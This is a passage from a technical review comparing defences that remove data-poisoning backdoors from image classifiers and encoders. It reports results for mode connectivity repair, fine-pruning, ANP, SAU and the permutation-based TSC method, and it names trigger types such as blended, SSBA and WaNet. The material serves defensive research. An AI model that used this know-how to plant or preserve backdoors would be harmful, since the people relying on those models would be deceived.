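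These results suggest that the one-model setting explains a substantial part of the gap but not all of it. The largest uncertainty is how well the original two-model method would perform against triggers that cover the whole image. Zhao and colleagues tried both settings, but their only backdoor trigger was a white block. Li and colleagues and Peng and colleagues tested MCR against many more triggers, but only with endpoints made from the suspect network.

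A controlled experiment could settle the question, starting with two networks trained separately on data poisoned with the same blended or sample-specific trigger. The experimenters would repair the first network three times, using as the other endpoint the second network, a fine-tuned copy of the first, or the first network itself. They would keep the clean images and training settings the same and compare the repaired networks at equal clean accuracy, because the same t changes the network by a different amount in each case. If only the separately trained endpoint removed the backdoor, the later failures would be due to having only one model. If the backdoor survived even with that endpoint, the 2020 success would be due more to the white-block trigger than to having two models.

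## How does it compare with fine-tuning and pruning in later benchmarks?

In the first experiments, mode connectivity repair (MCR) left a lower attack success rate than fine-tuning in 18 of 20 comparisons. Most later tests by other researchers were less favourable. MCR usually removes backdoors triggered by small patches, but it often barely weakens those whose triggers cover the whole image. In the largest comparison so far, it did worse than fine-pruning, which did worse than newer methods. The researchers who describe the curve's second endpoint made it from the suspect network, and this setup already weakens MCR.

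### The rival methods

Fine-pruning removes neurons that are inactive on clean images and then fine-tunes the rest of the network.

Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), the method of Li and colleagues, first fine-tunes a copy of the suspect network to serve as a teacher. The suspect network then trains on the clean set to classify images correctly and to match the teacher's attention maps, which record where in the image each group of layers is most active:

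loss = cross-entropy + β × (distance between the two networks' attention maps, summed over groups of layers)

Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) looks for neurons that are unusually sensitive to change. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, slightly increased or decreased the weights and biases of each neuron, choosing the changes that raised the clean loss most. Backdoored networks made more mistakes than a clean network under changes of the same size, and mostly chose the attacker's label, even though the images contained no trigger. ANP therefore learns a number between 0 and 1 for each neuron, called a mask, by minimising

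α × (clean loss) + (1 − α) × (clean loss under the worst small changes)

It then removes the neurons with the smallest masks. ResNet-18, a common residual network, has 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so a few hundred clean images are enough to train the masks.

Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, each step of fine-tuning with sharpness-aware minimisation (FT-SAM) first finds the point near the current weights where the clean loss is highest, then updates the current weights using the gradient at that point. This favours flat regions, where small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss. Since backdoored networks are unusually sensitive to such changes, training for flatness may weaken the backdoor.

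### Comparisons from 2021

Li and colleagues also ran fine-pruning and NAD in the tests on a small residual network described earlier, using the same 5% of the clean training data. The table lists the ASRs for these two methods and for MCR with the same model at both ends of the curve.

| Trigger | Fine-pruning | MCR | NAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small checkerboard (BadNets) | 99.7% | 4.7% | 4.8% |
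| Computed square (Trojan) | 41.0% | 41.3% | 19.6% |
| Blended random pattern (Blend) | 93.6% | 64.3% | 4.0% |
| Corner grid with added noise (CL) | 29.9% | 33.0% | 9.2% |
| Faint stripes (SIG) | 74.3% | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| Reflection (Refool) | 63.5% | 8.8% | 3.2% |
| Average | 67.0% | 25.6% | 7.2% |

MCR did much better than fine-pruning here and slightly better than NAD on two triggers. But the choice of network probably put fine-pruning at a disadvantage. Its last convolutional layer has few neurons, so Li and colleagues suspect that the same neurons handle both ordinary features and the trigger, which makes them hard to prune safely.

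NAD had an advantage of its own, because Li and colleagues set β separately for each attack. A defender who doesn't know the attack couldn't do that.

Li and colleagues suggest that MCR fails when triggers with complicated noise interfere with training the curve. The three triggers with the highest ASRs fit this explanation. MCR's success against faint stripes shows that it can easily remove even some triggers that cover the whole image.

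Wu and Wang gave each method 500 clean CIFAR-10 images, or 1% of the training set, to repair a ResNet-18. They tested six attacks and averaged the results over five runs.

| Repair | Average ASR | Average loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | – |
| Fine-pruning | 21.3% | 2.0 points |
| MCR (t = 0.3) | 16.3% | 7.7 points |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 12.4% | 3.5 points |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.02 | 3.0% | 7.0 points |
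| ANP | 1.2% | 1.5 points |

This comparison is strong evidence against using MCR when clean data are scarce. Fine-tuning at the higher learning rate resulted in a lower ASR than MCR for all six attacks and lost slightly less accuracy on average.

MCR fell furthest behind fine-tuning on the input-aware attack, which gives every image a different trigger. It left an ASR of 30% in the single-target version and 35% in the all-targets version, while both fine-tuning settings reduced the ASR to below 2%. But MCR reduced the blended trigger's ASR to 13.6%, compared with 64% in the test by Li and colleagues, even though it had a fifth as many clean images here.

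### Two different results from 2023

MCR's best later result comes from a test that used only patch triggers. In *DHBE*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2023) attacked ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 in three ways, each with square triggers of 2 × 2, 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 pixels. Their own method, DHBE, needs no clean data and trains a student network to imitate the suspect one while penalising strong reactions to small patches. MCR, NAD, fine-tuning and fine-pruning each had 2,000 clean images.

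The average attack success rate was 2.7% after mode connectivity repair (MCR), compared with 1.6% after DHBE, 3.6% after NAD, 14.3% after fine-tuning and 30.6% after fine-pruning. MCR's average clean accuracy was 90.2%, slightly below fine-tuning's 90.6% and well below DHBE's 94.3%.

Most of the gap between MCR and fine-tuning comes from one case. For a 5 × 5 patch planted without changing any labels, MCR left an ASR of 14%, while fine-tuning left 96%. Over the other eight cases, ASR averaged 1.3% after MCR and 4.0% after fine-tuning. Both methods usually removed patch backdoors, but MCR was more reliable.

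Yan and colleagues also showed that networks with a low ASR can still contain traces of a backdoor. When they pasted the same patch into each test image nine times instead of once, the average ASR across the three sizes of BadNets patch rose from 2% to 61% for the fine-tuned networks and from 4% to 62% for those repaired with NAD. They did not test MCR this way, so its low ASR on single patches may also overstate how much of the backdoor it removed.

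In *MEDIC*, Xu, Tao and colleagues made the task harder by training the backdoored networks with data augmentation, a common technique that randomly alters the training images. They compared training with and without augmentation on one backdoor, and augmentation made it much harder to remove. They tested nine attacks five times each, using the suspect network and a fine-tuned copy as MCR's endpoints. On CIFAR-10, each method had 5% of the data.

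| Attack | No repair | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | MCR | ANP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch with correct labels | 100% | 89.2% | 99.6% | 90.3% | 69.9% |
| Faint stripes | 94.5% | 68.3% | 41.9% | 56.3% | 73.9% |
| BadNets | 100% | 3.2% | 5.1% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Reflection | 34.2% | 7.6% | 5.7% | 4.6% | 5.0% |
| Warping | 96.5% | 13.2% | 4.7% | 4.4% | 5.6% |
| Coloured polygon | 99.9% | 60.4% | 47.9% | 39.4% | 47.3% |
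| Photo filter | 100% | 62.0% | 56.6% | 72.2% | 19.5% |
| Combination of ordinary objects | 79.3% | 37.1% | 36.4% | 9.4% | 33.4% |
| Trigger optimised against MEDIC | 98.5% | 94.9% | 77.7% | 86.7% | 24.4% |
| Average | 89.2% | 48.4% | 41.7% | 40.7% | 31.3% |

Mode connectivity repair (MCR) had a lower attack success rate (ASR) than fine-tuning for seven of the nine attacks, though its average was only about 8 percentage points lower. It did as well as fine-pruning and worse than adversarial neuron pruning (ANP). MEDIC itself, which trains a new network to copy the suspect network's most important activations on clean images, had an average ASR of 8%.

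MCR left an ASR of 1.6% or less for the faint stripes in both 2021 tests, but 56% here, which shows how much the result can depend on how the backdoored network was trained. Results for the harder triggers also varied between runs. For the polygon, the standard deviation of MCR's ASR was 21 points, so a single run could have made the method look either effective or ineffective.

### A common benchmark

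Scores are difficult to compare across papers because their set-ups differ. For example, after fine-pruning, a BadNets backdoor on CIFAR-10 had an attack success rate of 99.7% in the test by Li and colleagues, but about 5% in the tests by Wu and Wang and by Xu and colleagues.

Wu, Chen and colleagues responded to this problem in 2022 with *BackdoorBench*, a shared code base for attacks and defences. They argued that researchers often evaluated new methods too narrowly, partly because settings varied and the methods were hard to implement. Their paper compared nine defences, not including MCR. The project later added MCR to its code, but the module's documentation gives neither a date nor any scores. The most extensive MCR results using this code base come from Peng and colleagues in 2025.

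### The largest comparison

Peng and colleagues ran 12 attacks on CIFAR-10 at several poisoning rates, making 36 cases in all. The network was PreAct-ResNet18, a variant of ResNet-18. Each method had 5% of the clean training data, or 2,500 images. For MCR, they trained each curve for 200 epochs and kept the network at t = 0.4.

The table gives the ASR for nine of the attacks at a poisoning rate of 5%. A later section covers the other three, which are designed to make backdoors harder to remove.

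| Attack | Trigger | No repair | MCR | Fine-pruning | ANP | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | White square in a corner | 88.7% | 7.6% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Blended | Cartoon mixed into the image at 20% strength | 99.6% | 99.0% | 49.5% | 18.8% | 29.6% |
| Input-aware | Different pattern for each image | 90.2% | 95.5% | 35.2% | 0.2% | 2.9% |
| LF | Pattern designed by frequency analysis | 98.0% | 97.3% | 59.1% | 2.5% | 7.4% |
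| SSBA | Invisible pattern that varies by image | 94.9% | 92.1% | 16.3% | 0.1% | 2.9% |
| WaNet | Slight warping | 85.5% | 20.8% | 7.5% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| LC | Checkerboards in four corners, correct labels | 98.3% | 99.9% | 73.0% | 13.8% | 57.2% |
| SIG | Faint stripes, correct labels | 95.1% | 95.8% | 43.0% | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| Narcissus | Optimised pattern, correct labels | 90.9% | 86.6% | 68.6% | 49.3% | 27.9% |

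Of the four repairs, MCR left the highest attack success rate against each of these attacks. It beat fine-pruning in only three of the 36 cases. In ten cases, the attack succeeded more often after MCR than before.

Peng and colleagues call a repair successful if the ASR ends up below 15%. They repeated the comparison with 22 cases on ImageNet100, which has larger photographs in a hundred classes, using a 50-layer residual network. The numbers of successful repairs were as follows.

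| Method | CIFAR-10 (36 cases) | ImageNet100 (22 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| MCR | 6 | 2 |
| Fine-pruning | 11 | 7 |
| Neural Cleanse | 18 | 11 |
| I-BAU | 20 | 9 |
| ANP | 21 | 4 |
| FT-SAM | 21 | 6 |
| SAU | 32 | 20 |

Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger and then trains the network to ignore it. I-BAU and SAU train the network to resist the most damaging small changes to its input. For every method, these totals include one success per dataset that didn't depend on the repair, because the attack's success rate was already below 15% without it.

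On ImageNet100, MCR failed even against the white square. With 0.5% of the training images poisoned, it left an ASR of 99.7%, while fine-pruning left 9.8%. ANP also left 94%, so MCR was not the only defense that did poorly on this dataset. In six of the 22 cases, the attack succeeded more often after MCR than before. The largest rise was for the LC attack at 1% poisoning, from 33% to 77%.

MCR came closest to fine-pruning on German traffic signs, where it succeeded in 12 of 28 cases and fine-pruning in 13. It removed the white-square backdoor at every poisoning rate, leaving an attack success rate (ASR) of about 4%, but barely affected the blended-trigger backdoor. Three of each method's successes were against attacks that failed even without a repair. One of MCR's 12 also looks doubtful, because its ASR for an attack called SAPA was 0% at a poisoning rate of 0.5% but almost 100% at 1% and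 5%.

### High clean accuracy with the backdoor still in place

MCR preserved clean accuracy very well. Among the eight methods that Peng and colleagues tested, including their own, it ranked in the top three in 35 of the 36 CIFAR-10 cases. On ImageNet100, it had or tied for the highest clean accuracy in 18 of 22 cases, and the repaired network was more accurate than the original in all but one.

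High clean accuracy is of little use when the backdoor survives. Neural Cleanse leaves a network unchanged if it finds no trigger, and it missed the blended trigger at 5% poisoning. Clean accuracy therefore stayed at 93.7%, the best of any method, but the attack success rate stayed at 99.6%. MCR produced nearly the same result after 200 epochs of training, with 93.2% clean accuracy and a 99.0% attack success rate.

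FT-SAM succeeded in 21 of the 36 CIFAR-10 cases, while MCR succeeded in 6. Its clean accuracy was within 1.6 points of MCR's in every case, so giving up more accuracy can't explain the difference. ANP may have removed more backdoors than MCR partly because it gave up more accuracy. After removing the white square at 5% poisoning, it had only 86% clean accuracy, compared with MCR's 92%.

MCR's accuracy advantage also disappeared when Peng and colleagues applied the methods to a CIFAR-10 network with no backdoor. MCR reduced accuracy from 93.1% to 91.0%, while fine-pruning reduced it to 92.1% and FT-SAM to 91.3%. A defender who repairs every downloaded network as a precaution would therefore lose slightly more accuracy with MCR than with fine-pruning or FT-SAM.

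### The effect of the poisoning rate

MCR works better against heavily poisoned networks than lightly poisoned ones. Four of its six CIFAR-10 successes came at a poisoning rate of 10%, the highest in the test. For the white square, the attack success rate after repair was 2% at 10% poisoning, 8% at 5% and 18% at 1%. For WaNet, it was 0.7% at 10% and 21% at 5%. Poisoning fewer images may therefore make the backdoor harder to remove, though the attack may also work less well before repair.

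Two of the successes at 10% were against LC and SIG, which the curve didn't weaken at all at 5%. This is probably because both attacks add the trigger only to images from the target class, in this case aeroplanes, which make up exactly 10% of CIFAR-10's training images. At that rate every aeroplane has the trigger, leaving no ordinary ones to train on.

The accuracy figures fit this explanation. Before the repair, both networks had a clean accuracy of about 84.5%, compared with 93.3% at 5% poisoning. The difference is roughly what a network would lose if it couldn't recognise ordinary aeroplanes. Such a network would have a high loss on the aeroplanes in the clean set, so training the curve would have to change how it recognises the target class. MCR raised clean accuracy to about 90% and reduced the ASR to 13% for LC and 1% for SIG. At 5% poisoning, the network already recognised ordinary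 aeroplanes, so clean training had little to correct.

On ImageNet100, a poisoning rate of 1% also covers about one whole class, but MCR failed against both attacks. The target class supplies only about 1% of the clean images in this dataset, so even a high loss on them barely changes the average loss.

The trend doesn't hold for every attack. Against the input-aware trigger, MCR left an ASR of 61% at 10% poisoning, 95% at 5% and 80% at 1%.

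### The effect of the network's design

Peng and colleagues also tested MCR on VGG19-BN, a 19-layer VGG network with batch normalisation, and on Inception-v3, which processes an image through several parallel branches. They used CIFAR-10 with a 5% poisoning rate. The ASRs after repair differed greatly from those for PreAct-ResNet18.

| Attack | PreAct-ResNet18 | VGG19-BN | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
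| BadNets | 7.6% | 55.2% | 70.2% |
| Blended | 99.0% | 96.6% | 91.6% |
| Input-aware | 95.5% | 5.4% | 1.4% |
| LF | 97.3% | 1.0% | 22.2% |
| SSBA | 92.1% | 81.8% | 62.7% |
| WaNet | 20.8% | 2.5% | 5.4% |
| LC | 99.9% | 100% | 96.6% |
| SIG | 95.8% | 99.9% | 92.0% |

None of the three architectures was consistently easier to repair. MCR removed the white square only from the residual network, and the input-aware trigger only from the other two. It barely weakened the LF attack in the residual network but nearly eliminated it from VGG19-BN. If MCR removes a trigger from one network, a defender therefore can't assume it will remove the same trigger from another.

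Clean accuracy before repair may explain why MCR removed some backdoors and not others. In VGG19-BN, clean accuracy was 87% to 89% after the three attacks that MCR removed, and 91% or 92% after the five that survived. The curve raised accuracy in the first three cases and lowered it in the other five. In Inception-v3, the two backdoors that MCR removed were also in the two least accurate networks. As with the missing aeroplanes, training is more likely to move the curve away from the backdoored weights when the network still makes mistakes on clean images.

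But MCR doesn't always remove the backdoor when a network's accuracy has room to improve. It raised the accuracy of the residual network with the input-aware trigger from 91.5% to 92.9%, but the attack still succeeded 95% of the time. On ImageNet100, it raised the accuracy of a network with the same kind of trigger by 7 points, and the attack still succeeded 52% of the time.

These tests on VGG19-BN and Inception-v3 included only MCR and its proposed successor, so they don't show whether fine-pruning or ANP depends as much on the network's architecture.

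### Networks trained without labels

Curve training can use whatever loss the network was originally trained with, so MCR doesn't require labelled images. Peng and colleagues used this to repair encoders, which turn an image into a list of features. They trained a small classifier on those features for each later task.

SimCLR trains an encoder to give similar features to two altered versions of the same image. In the BadEncoder attack, the attacker also trains it to give triggered images the features of a chosen class. Peng and colleagues compared the ASRs after MCR at t = 0.25 with those after SSL-Cleanse, a defence designed for such encoders.

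| Encoder's training data | Later task | No repair | MCR | SSL-Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Objects (STL10) | 99.7% | 7.9% | 2.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs | 98.8% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | 98.7% | 65.6% | 8.0% |
| ImageNet | Objects (STL10) | 99.0% | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| ImageNet | German traffic signs | 99.8% | 0.1% | 1.8% |
| ImageNet | House numbers (SVHN) | 99.2% | 34.2% | 8.0% |

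MCR did much better here than on most ordinary classifiers. The trigger was again a white square in the corner, so this is consistent with MCR's other results against patch triggers.

Against CTRL, a backdoor attack with an invisible trigger, mode connectivity repair (MCR) left attack success rates of 12% to 53% in eight tests. Only two were below 15%, and in both the attack had been weak before the repair. SSL-Cleanse left rates of at most 10%.

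Two of the strong supervised methods damaged the encoders. When Peng and colleagues applied I-BAU and SAU to the CIFAR-10 encoder together with its object classifier, clean accuracy fell from 77% to 30% with I-BAU and 22% with SAU. With MCR, it was 75%. So MCR has a practical advantage over these methods for encoders, although SSL-Cleanse removed the backdoors more reliably.

MCR failed on CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions. The ASR stayed above 96% in all ten tests. But Peng and colleagues trained for only two epochs on about 120,000 images, in batches of 32,768. If each epoch used every image once, that is about eight updates of the control point. Their own method succeeded with a similarly short schedule for each curve, but a longer run might still have improved MCR's result.

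### Were the tests fair to MCR?

Every comparison in this section that includes MCR comes from researchers proposing a competing method, who had more reason to find the best settings for their own method than for MCR. Even so, Yan and colleagues found that MCR removed patches better than fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD.

Zhao and colleagues advised choosing t, the position on the curve, by how much clean accuracy the defender is willing to lose, rather than fixing it at 0.3 or 0.4. In the tests by Peng and colleagues, MCR often lost less than one point of clean accuracy, although the original rule allowed six, so the defender could have given up more accuracy to remove the backdoor. A different t wouldn't always have helped, because the SSBA backdoor survived along the whole curve.

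More aggressive training is a more promising option. When Wu and Wang doubled the learning rate for fine-tuning, the average ASR fell from 12% to 3%, but accuracy also fell by 3.5 points. A similar test of MCR would show whether conservative training settings partly explain its weakness.

Peng and colleagues gave MCR more training than fine-pruning, though. They trained its curves for 200 epochs with an initial learning rate of 0.02, and ran fine-pruning for 100 epochs at 0.01. They also set the pruning rate to only 1%. If that means they removed 1% of the neurons, this version of fine-pruning was little more than ordinary fine-tuning. The comparison would then suggest that a defender with one suspect network would usually do better to fine-tune it than to train a curve.

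The one-model setting is the more serious limitation, because it means that these results apply only to someone who has downloaded a single network.

### Newer defences

SAU, from 2023, was the strongest existing method in the comparison by Peng and colleagues, but it sometimes seriously damaged the network. At 1% poisoning with the white square, it reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93% to 65%. On ImageNet100, its clean accuracy was between 67% and 79%, compared with 82% to 86% for MCR. The 2025 successor to MCR reduced the success rate of every attack in these supervised tests to below 15%, also with some loss of accuracy.

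Researchers have also tested defenses on more kinds of networks and backdoors. In *Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, Yang (2026) first trains the suspect network to widen the gap between its scores for the backdoor class and the other classes, then removes the channels that changed most so that later fine-tuning is less likely to revive the backdoor. The experiments include vision transformers (a newer design for image classifiers) and conditional backdoors, which become active only after the user compresses the network by pruning it or storing its weights less precisely. None of the MCR tests described above included either.

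## Does connecting the model to a permuted copy of itself work better?

Mode connectivity repair (MCR) often fails when the defender has only one model, because a fine-tuned copy is too close to the original. Peng and colleagues instead use a copy with its neurons in a different order. This permuted copy computes the same function, but its weights are far from the original's. Their method, Two-stage Symmetry Connectivity (TSC), trains two curves per round and usually runs for three rounds. It brought the attack success rate (ASR) below 15% in all 86 of their supervised tests and usually lowered clean accuracy by a few points.

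### One round of the method

Each round has seven steps:

1. Copy the current network and reorder the copy's neurons so that their activations on the clean set match the original's as badly as possible.
2. Train a quadratic Bezier curve between the network and the permuted copy for 200 epochs, using only the clean set.
3. Take the network at t = 0.4.
4. Reorder the neurons of that network to match the current network's as well as possible.
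5. Train another curve between the current network and the realigned one, again for 200 epochs on the clean set.
6. Take the network at t = 0.4 on this curve.
7. Fine-tune it for five epochs at a very low learning rate. The result is the starting network for the next round.

The permuted copy is a useful endpoint because the straight line from the model to it crosses a loss barrier, as in the earlier two-neuron example, so the curve has to bend around the barrier.

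In the plots by Peng and colleagues, both clean accuracy and ASR fall quickly towards the midpoint of the curve to the permuted copy. Steps 4 to 6 recover some of the accuracy by connecting the damaged network back to the current one. Along this second curve, ASR still falls as t rises to 0.5, but accuracy drops much less.

One round is usually not enough. Suppose training bent neither curve and step 4 left the neurons in place. The network from step 3 would be 60% current network and 40% permuted copy. Step 6 would mix 40% of that network with 60% of the current one, so the result would be 84% current network and 16% permuted copy. Apart from what training changes, each round therefore produces a network fairly close to the one it started with.

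### Finding the worst match

Reordering a layer means rearranging the rows of its weight matrix and making the matching change to the columns of the next layer's matrix. For layer l,

new W_l = P_l · W_l · P_{l−1}ᵀ

where P_l is a permutation matrix, a grid of zeros with a single 1 in each row and column.

To choose P_l, the defender runs the clean images through the network and calculates how strongly the activations of each pair of neurons in the layer are correlated. Suppose a layer has three neurons with these correlations:

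| | Copy's A | Copy's B | Copy's C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original's A | 1 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Original's B | 0.6 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Original's C | −0.2 | 0.1 | 1 |

The defender has to put one of the copy's neurons opposite each of the original's, with the lowest possible total correlation. There are six ways to do this:

| Copy's neurons opposite A, B and C | Total correlation |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3.0 |
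| B, A, C | 2.2 |
| A, C, B | 1.2 |
| C, B, A | 0.6 |
| B, C, A | 0.5 |
| C, A, B | 0.5 |

Always picking the lowest remaining correlation would swap A and C and pair B with itself, for a total of 0.6. The lowest possible total is 0.5, which two orderings give.

A layer with hundreds of neurons has far too many orderings to list. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best one by subtracting numbers from whole rows or columns of the correlation table. Subtracting a number from a row lowers the total of every ordering by the same amount, so the best ordering stays the best. Here the algorithm subtracts the smallest number in each row from that row, and then does the same for each column:

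| | Copy's A | Copy's B | Copy's C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original's A | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Original's B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Original's C | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |

No entry is negative now, so an ordering made only of zeros would be the best possible. None exists yet, because the original's A and B both have their only zero under the copy's C. The algorithm therefore subtracts 0.5 from those two rows and adds 0.5 to the last column:

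| | Copy's A | Copy's B | Copy's C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original's A | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Original's B | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Original's C | 0 | 0 | 1.7 |

The zeros now allow exactly the two orderings with a total of 0.5.

If each neuron's activations have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the average squared distance between two neurons' activations is 2(1 − r), where r is their correlation, so a lower correlation means a larger distance. The original order has a total distance of 0, and the two best orderings have a total of 5.

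In step 4, the defender runs the same algorithm but maximizes the total correlation. Researchers often solve this problem when merging networks. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) notes that all three alignment methods in *Git Re-Basin* rely on this kind of one-to-one assignment.

### The theorem

Peng and colleagues support the method with a theorem about the distance between two networks' activations. For layer l and a set of images D, they define

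M_l(A, B; D) = Σ ‖x_l^A − x_l^B‖², summed over the images in D

where x_l^A is the list of activations in layer l of network A.

The theorem compares two possible partners, B and C, for the same network A. If B's activations are at least as close to A's as C's are in every layer, then the upper bound on the average loss along the curve from A to B is no higher than the one for the curve from A to C. In symbols, if M_l(A, B; D) ≤ M_l(A, C; D) for every l, there are bounds such that

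L(A to B) ≤ U(A, B) and L(A to C) ≤ U(A, C), with U(A, B) ≤ U(A, C)

The theorem also requires that the weights of B and C have the same overall size in each layer, and that the same holds for the deviations d that bend the two curves. The activation function and the loss must be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a change in the input changes the output by at most a fixed multiple of that change.

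A corollary applies this to reordering. Let B̂ be B with its neurons matched to A's as well as possible, and B′ be B with them matched as badly as possible. Then

U(A, B̂) ≤ U(A, B) ≤ U(A, B′)

Reordering doesn't change the size of the weights, so the condition on the endpoints holds automatically.

The proof follows an image x₀ through the network. In the first layer, the activations at position t differ from A's by at most

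t·‖x_1^B − x_1^A‖ + 2t(1 − t)·‖d_1‖·‖x₀‖

The first term grows with the distance between the endpoints' activations. In each later layer, the proof multiplies the accumulated difference by the size of the weights and adds a new term for that layer's distance. A larger distance in any layer can only raise the final bound.

### What the theorem leaves unexplained

The theorem shows that TSC raises an upper bound on the loss for poisoned samples, but the loss itself can stay low. If the bound is 5 on one curve and 50 on another, the loss could still be 0.1 on both. Peng and colleagues make a stronger claim, describing the theorem as a proof that TSC raises the loss itself "while maintaining bounded clean accuracy". Guaranteeing that the backdoor is gone would require a lower bound on the loss for triggered images.

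The theorem also covers only plain layered networks, whereas the networks in the experiments have batch normalisation, and most have shortcut connections. It requires both curves to bend equally, which is unrealistic because a curve that meets a barrier will probably bend more. But this doesn't undermine the ordering, since a larger bend also raises the bound.

A more serious problem is that the theorem applies equally to clean and triggered images. The distance between a network and an exact copy is zero, so reordering the copy can only increase that distance, whichever images go through the network. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the bound also loosens for clean images, which is why they added the second curve.

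They use the theorem again to argue that the second curve keeps the loss on triggered images high. The realigned network responds to those images differently from the backdoored one, so the two are farther apart than they would be if the partner still had the backdoor. But this greater distance too only raises an upper bound, which doesn't guarantee that the loss is high.

The theorem therefore can't explain why the repair damages the backdoor more than it damages ordinary classification. The most likely cause, as suggested earlier for MCR, is that training on clean images alone restores ordinary classification but not the backdoor.

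This explanation requires a distant endpoint, but it need not be the most distant one. A random reordering would also mismatch nearly all the neurons in a wide layer. Peng and colleagues varied the curve position, the number of rounds and the network design, but they did not compare the worst match with a random one. The Hungarian algorithm may therefore be unnecessary in step 1, though step 4 needs a good match.

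### Results on ordinary classifiers

The 86 supervised tests cover CIFAR-10, ImageNet100 and German traffic signs. In five of them, the attack had already failed before any repair. With 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images poisoned, TSC lowered the attack success rate from 99.61% to 10.53% for the blended trigger and from 94.91% to 2.18% for the invisible SSBA trigger, while MCR left both above 90%.

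The table compares TSC with SAU, the strongest existing method in these tests, on CIFAR-10 at 5% poisoning. The last two columns give clean accuracy, then ASR.

| Attack | Clean accuracy before repair | TSC | SAU |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 92.6% | 89.2% / 1.9% | 89.3% / 1.7% |
| Blended | 93.7% | 90.1% / 10.5% | 90.7% / 7.7% |
| Input-aware | 91.5% | 90.4% / 5.1% | 91.6% / 1.7% |
| LF | 93.4% | 88.5% / 3.8% | 90.6% / 1.7% |
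| SSBA | 93.3% | 89.4% / 2.2% | 91.3% / 2.1% |
| WaNet | 91.8% | 90.5% / 1.3% | 91.7% / 2.0% |
| LC | 93.3% | 90.0% / 2.4% | 91.5% / 1.5% |
| SIG | 93.3% | 90.4% / 2.2% | 90.6% / 0.4% |
| Narcissus | 93.7% | 91.4% / 14.5% | 90.7% / 1.6% |

SAU did slightly better on both measures for most of these attacks. It left a lower ASR than TSC in 24 of the 36 CIFAR-10 cases. TSC's perfect record also depends on the 15% threshold. With a threshold of 10%, each method would have succeeded in 31 cases.

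TSC's main advantage over SAU is that it had no bad failures. At 1% poisoning, SAU left an attack success rate of 36% for the blended trigger and 34% for SIG, while TSC left 12% and 11%. On ImageNet100, TSC also had higher clean accuracy than SAU in 21 of 22 cases, by 4.6 points on average.

When FT-SAM, the fine-tuning method that favours flat regions, works, it often loses less clean accuracy than TSC. For SSBA at 5% poisoning, it lowered the ASR to 2.9% and kept 92.7% clean accuracy, 3 points more than TSC. But it failed in 15 of the 36 CIFAR-10 cases, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell whether it has failed in their case.

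TSC was also much less sensitive to the network's design than MCR. At 5% poisoning on CIFAR-10, TSC's highest ASR across eight attacks was 9.1% for the 19-layer VGG network and 6.9% for Inception-v3.

### The price in clean accuracy

On CIFAR-10, networks that started with a clean accuracy above 92.5% lost 2 to 5 points, 3 on average. On ImageNet100, networks that started above 83% lost 2.6 to 9 points, 5.5 on average. The largest loss came from removing the blended trigger at 1% poisoning, which lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 75.9%. Losses on traffic signs were below 2 points.

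TSC increased clean accuracy in eight CIFAR-10 cases, but all eight networks started with relatively low accuracy. Four of them had WaNet or input-aware backdoors. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) found that BackdoorBench's default settings for these two attacks never lower the learning rate, which leaves the networks under-trained. Such gains are therefore misleading, because almost any further training improves these networks. Fine-tuning raised accuracy by about 2 points in a network trained with these settings on practically no poisoned images.

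Peng and colleagues built their supervised experiments mainly on BackdoorBench. They report gradually lowering the learning rate, but their WaNet and input-aware networks start below most of the others on CIFAR-10, so the same fault may explain the gains.

Xu, Xu and Zhu recommend also running each defence on a network trained in the same way but without poisoning, to separate the damage a repair does to any network from the effect of the backdoor. TSC's paper is one of only two they name that had already reported this test for a new defence. TSC lowered the accuracy of a clean network by 2.0 points on CIFAR-10, 0.9 on traffic signs and 2.9 on ImageNet100. In their own CIFAR-10 tests with the same kind of network, Xu, Xu and Zhu measured accuracy drops of 0.13 points for fine-tuning and 2.7 for SAU.

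Much of TSC's accuracy loss therefore seems to come from the procedure itself. The results on clean networks need replication, though, because MCR also lowered accuracy by 2.9 points on the clean ImageNet100 network but slightly raised it on most of the backdoored networks that started with similar accuracy.

### The effects of position and number of rounds

Peng and colleagues varied t and the number of rounds on CIFAR-10 at 5% poisoning and averaged the results over 12 attacks. When t moved beyond 0.5, accuracy recovered but the backdoor became harder to remove, reversing the trade-off described earlier. Extra rounds lowered clean accuracy somewhat but made the results more consistent across attacks.

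The number of rounds needed depends on the poisoning rate. At 10%, one or two rounds were enough for BadNets, input-aware and LC. At 1%, it took three rounds to bring every attack below the threshold. A defender can't measure the attack success rate and so doesn't know when to stop. Peng and colleagues therefore recommend three rounds at t = 0.4, and more for a cautious defender.

They chose these settings after testing them against the same CIFAR-10 attacks used in the main results, so those results may be slightly inflated. But the settings also worked on the two other datasets and the two other network designs, so this can't account for much of TSC's success.

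### Encoders trained without labels

Peng and colleagues used two rounds at t = 0.25 for encoders. The table shows the effect on those with the BadEncoder backdoor. In the zero-shot tests, CLIP classified images by matching them with written class names, without a separately trained classifier.

| Encoder | Later task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, CIFAR-10 | Objects (STL10) | 76.7% | 71.1% | 4.4% |
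| SimCLR, CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | 63.1% | 64.1% | 10.3% |
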